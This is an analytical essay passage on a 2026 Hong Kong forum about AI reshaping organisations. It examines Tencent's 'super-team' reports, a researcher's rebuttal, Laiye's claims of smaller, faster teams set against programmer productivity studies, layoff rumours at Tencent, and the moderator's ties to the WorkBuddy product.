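The guests talked more about people than about technology when they discussed obstacles. Fan said that most Chinese companies paid for AI out of innovation budgets, which they could easily cut, and that many worried about data security. Zhou had expected lawyers and headhunters to be early customers but found that they guarded what they knew. A headhunter may keep a private spreadsheet of one or two thousand candidates and refuse to share it with the firm because they fear becoming dispensable.

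Fan also suggested that the most valuable AI-native businesses might be ordinary ones, such as chain stores or online exporters, that organised themselves around agents from the start. Yuan took this to mean a company that begins with a strong team of "digital employees". Wu expected inertia to make established companies slower, and wanted to see more cases first, perhaps from Silicon Valley.

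## AI inside organisations: the 2026 forum and the reports behind it

Two years after the roundtable on investment, Yuan moderated another at the AI & Society Forum, this one on how AI was changing organisations. The institute and the University of Hong Kong's law faculty held the forum on 26 May 2026, and the transcript came out in June. More than 300 people attended the forum, according to the law faculty's *AI&S (AI & Society) Forum 2026* (2026).

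During the discussion Yuan referred to a 2025 report on how companies change when they adopt AI, and to another on "super-teams" that came out at the forum.

### The two reports

The 2025 report divides a company's AI transformation into three levels: business, organisation and mindset. Zhou's headhunter with the private spreadsheet illustrates these levels. At the business level, a recruitment firm might use AI to match candidates with vacancies. At the organisation level, it might then need fewer people to search and more to talk to clients. The headhunter got stuck at the mindset level, and the AI is of little use without that spreadsheet.

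The division helps explain how a company can buy good software and get little from it, but the levels overlap. Fear about jobs is behind the headhunter's secrecy, even though the secrecy looks like a matter of mindset. A promise from the firm might ease that fear, but a training course won't.

Yuan cited this report as the moderator. She evidently finds the three levels useful, but that isn't enough to make her their author.

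The same goes for the second report, *From Super Individuals to Super Teams: A Research Report on AI-Driven Organizational Change*. The law faculty's announcement credits no individual authors and describes no sample or method. It does list the companies whose experience the forum presented: Laiye Technology, Workstream, and Tencent itself with WorkBuddy, its AI agent for office work. Cases like these can show that some small teams work with AI, but not how common such teams are or how many companies tried the same thing and gave up.

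Tencent's cloud business set out its own version of the idea ten days later, when it launched a company edition of WorkBuddy in Beijing. IT168's *AI Agent下半场，从超级个体到超级团队* (2026) reports that Liu Yi, the executive in charge, said AI can make an individual up to ten times as efficient but companies struggle to connect such people. One employee's prompts and results stay with that employee, and general-purpose models don't contain the company's rules or project experience. Liu's remedy is a shared workspace where people and agents see the same material. Finished work goes back into a company knowledge base, which other people's agents draw on for the next job. The problem is plausible and the remedy may well help, but Liu was promoting a Tencent product.

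### An objection from inside the institute

In an August 2026 article called *为什么超级个体不需要超级团队？* ("Why don't super-individuals need super-teams?"), Wang Huanchao, a senior researcher at the Tencent Research Institute, argued that "super-team" is a false concept. Wang accepts that super-individuals are real, citing evidence including the start-up programme Y Combinator, where teams of one or two people made up 41% of the spring 2026 intake, up from 12% in 2020.

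Wang starts with an experiment that the French agricultural engineer Maximilien Ringelmann reported in 1913, in which workers pulled on a rope attached to a force gauge. One person pulled 63 kilograms on average. In a group of three the average was 53 each, and in a group of eight it was 31. The eight together pulled 248 kilograms, about half the 504 they would have pulled at full strength. Wang argues that AI will not recover this loss.

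Wang also argues that companies used to build teams because they could only add a missing skill by adding a person who had it. AI now supplies skills such as coding and design on demand, but taste and independent judgement remain scarce, and people can't write them down as a procedure or settle them in a meeting. If a company puts several people with strong judgement together, they will either compromise or go their own ways. Wang would rather have one person make the decisions and many carry them out, with AI doing much of that work but never deciding.

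The rope-pulling example is a weaker argument than it looks. Eight people pulled only half of what they should have, but they still pulled almost four times as much as one person, and a company with a heavy load may accept the waste. Everyone on a rope also does the same thing, while a product team combines people who know different things. Wang's point about judgement is better, but the article gives too little weight to the fact that someone directing a dozen obedient agents has nobody in a position to tell them the whole idea is wrong.

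### Smaller teams and faster products

Hu Yichuan of Laiye Technology, a Chinese automation software company, made the most concrete claim on Yuan's panel. Hu described product teams shrinking from 20 or 30 people to under ten, and said product work had become at least five times as fast.

The size of the gain depends on what "five times as fast" refers to. Suppose a team shrinks from 25 people to nine. If the nine finish a product in a fifth of the time the 25 took, each person's output has risen about fourteenfold (5 × 25/9). If instead each person works five times as fast, the team's total output is only 1.8 times what it was (5 × 9/25). A fivefold gain per person would be impressive, and a fourteenfold gain astonishing. Either way, the claim is one company's account of its own field, with no comparison group.

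Two studies of programmers from 2026 give some idea of what is normal. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed changes to the code) per developer did double. The share that the firm later reversed did not rise, which is good news for AI coding because a lot of bad code should have led to more reversals. But a developer told to double output can also split one change into two, so the count may overstate the extra work. Even if it doesn't, the gain is well short of fivefold.

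In the other study, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads did not rise to match.

A gap like this is what one would expect if AI speeds up some steps and leaves others alone. If coding takes a share p of the time needed for a release, and AI makes coding s times as fast, then the whole job becomes

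1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast. A rise of 180% means s = 2.8. The whole job then speeds up by 30% if p is about 36%, in other words if a little over a third of the work is coding and the rest is deciding what to build, reviewing, testing and so on. (This is rough, because 180% is the top of a range and more activity isn't quite the same as more speed.) For the whole job to go five times as fast, AI would have to speed up at least 80% of it, and that is if it did its part instantly.

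So coding tools alone are unlikely to explain Hu's figure. It could still be right if AI also took over much of the design and testing, or if the smaller team helped. A team of 25 has 300 pairs of people who may need to keep each other informed, while a team of nine has 36. Some of the gain may therefore come from the smaller team, which a company could try without AI.

Separating the two effects requires varying team size and AI use independently, and *The Cybernetic Teammate* reports an experiment that did this. The experiment randomly assigned 776 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble to work alone or with one colleague, and with or without AI, on real product innovation problems. People working alone with AI performed as well as pairs without it. This supports the general direction of Hu's account, and Wang's view that AI can stand in for a colleague's skills. But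 the effect is much smaller than the one Hu described. One person matched two at developing product ideas, whereas Hu described a team cut by more than half and a large increase in speed as well.

### What Yuan said about hours, costs and jobs

Yuan's remarks on the panel were less positive than Hu's figures. She talked about longer working hours and the cost of heavy AI use, and she treated job losses as an open question. Her main job was to draw out the other speakers, and she made these comments in passing, but they are her own words.

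Longer hours matter when judging any claim about productivity. If people go from 50 hours a week to 60, a fivefold rise in weekly output is still more than fourfold per hour, but a 30% rise shrinks to about 8%. The extra hours would therefore explain little of the rise Hu claims, but could account for most of a gain like the one Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in releases. Longer hours also fit badly with Yuan's hope for human–machine symbiosis, unless people work late because they enjoy it.

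How easily a company can recover what it spends on AI depends on whether it cuts staff. A company that goes from 25 people to nine saves 16 salaries, so it could spend almost 1.8 salaries on AI for each remaining employee before losing money. A company that keeps all 25 has to earn back the full cost through better or additional products, which is harder if customers don't want more of them.

Tencent benefits from heavy AI use. In November 2026 its leaders said that WorkBuddy, about eight months after its launch, supplied more tokens than any other AI product in China. 凤凰网科技's *腾讯总办号召AI时代“再创业”* (2026), an article from the news site ifeng's technology desk, points out that Tencent had not published how it counted. Even an exact count would only measure how much AI customers used, which for them is closer to a cost than a result.

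If teams shrink from 25 people to nine, as in Hu's numbers, a company needs 2.8 times as many teams to keep the same number of jobs, and there has to be demand for what the new teams make. Downloads stayed flat even as more software reached the market, which is a discouraging sign for that demand.

On 11 November 2026, the company's anniversary and six months after the forum, a rumour spread among Tencent employees that half of them would lose their jobs. 凤凰网科技's *腾讯不养闲人* (2026), whose title means "Tencent doesn't keep idlers", traces the rumour to a speech in which the chief executive, Ma Huateng, said that half the staff should defend the existing business by working more efficiently while the other half looked for new business built on AI. A person close to the company called the rumour false. However, many departments had already made adjustments in early September, with a two-month grace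 period, and several employees said that their colleagues were now waiting to be called in for a talk.

Tencent's leaders wanted small teams as the basic unit and thought the company might need fewer management posts, according to the *21st Century Business Herald*'s *腾讯发文* (2026). They said the aim now was to get more done, in contrast to an earlier round of cost-cutting. A company that grows fast enough could need fewer management posts and still aim to do more, but that aim doesn't guarantee another job for a manager whose post disappears. Yuan was right in May not to declare the matter settled.

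### Who named WorkBuddy

A Tencent product manager on the panel credited Yuan with helping to name WorkBuddy. The product had gone on sale only about two months before the forum, so she must have been in touch with the people making it before then. She was therefore moderating a discussion that included a product she had helped to name. That isn't improper, but it means she was not a neutral moderator on how well WorkBuddy works.

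The remark shows little more than that she helped name a product, which is different from designing it and could have taken an afternoon. A colleague said it on stage about the person running the session, when people tend to be generous with credit. "Helping" might mean anything from joining a brainstorm to supplying the winning word. Half the name may already have been settled, since Liu also runs a Tencent coding product called CodeBuddy. Most importantly, the story has no bearing on whether anyone at Tencent Cloud influenced the institute's findings.

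Credits and joint publications are better evidence of how close the institute's research is to Tencent's business. The Tencent Research Institute produced its 2025 report on ten AI trends jointly with Tencent's Youtu Lab, its cloud AI business and its technology news service. Yuan wrote the first chapter, and the editorial board included Wu Yunsheng, a vice president of Tencent Cloud who also heads Youtu Lab. The institute worked with Tencent Cloud again, and with the research firm Gartner, on a report about AI agents in companies. *From Hype to Reality*, by Data Thinking Notes, describes that report's main tool, a "compass" that companies can use to assess how mature an agent's uses are and plan their adoption. Companies that finish such a plan are likely customers for Tencent Cloud.

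It is unclear why "From super-individuals to super-teams" was both the title of a research report in May and the theme of a product launch in June. The two groups may have planned this together, or one may have borrowed from the other. Both may also have picked up a fashionable phrase, since Wang complains that "super-team" appears in almost every white paper on organisations in the age of AI.

Jason Si, one of the keynote speakers, also has a tie to the forum's academic partner. He holds a senior research post at the University of Hong Kong, according to CUHK Law's *Jason 个人信息* (2026). Despite these ties, the institute published Wang's article on its own WeChat account, less than three months after Tencent Cloud had used the idea to sell WorkBuddy.
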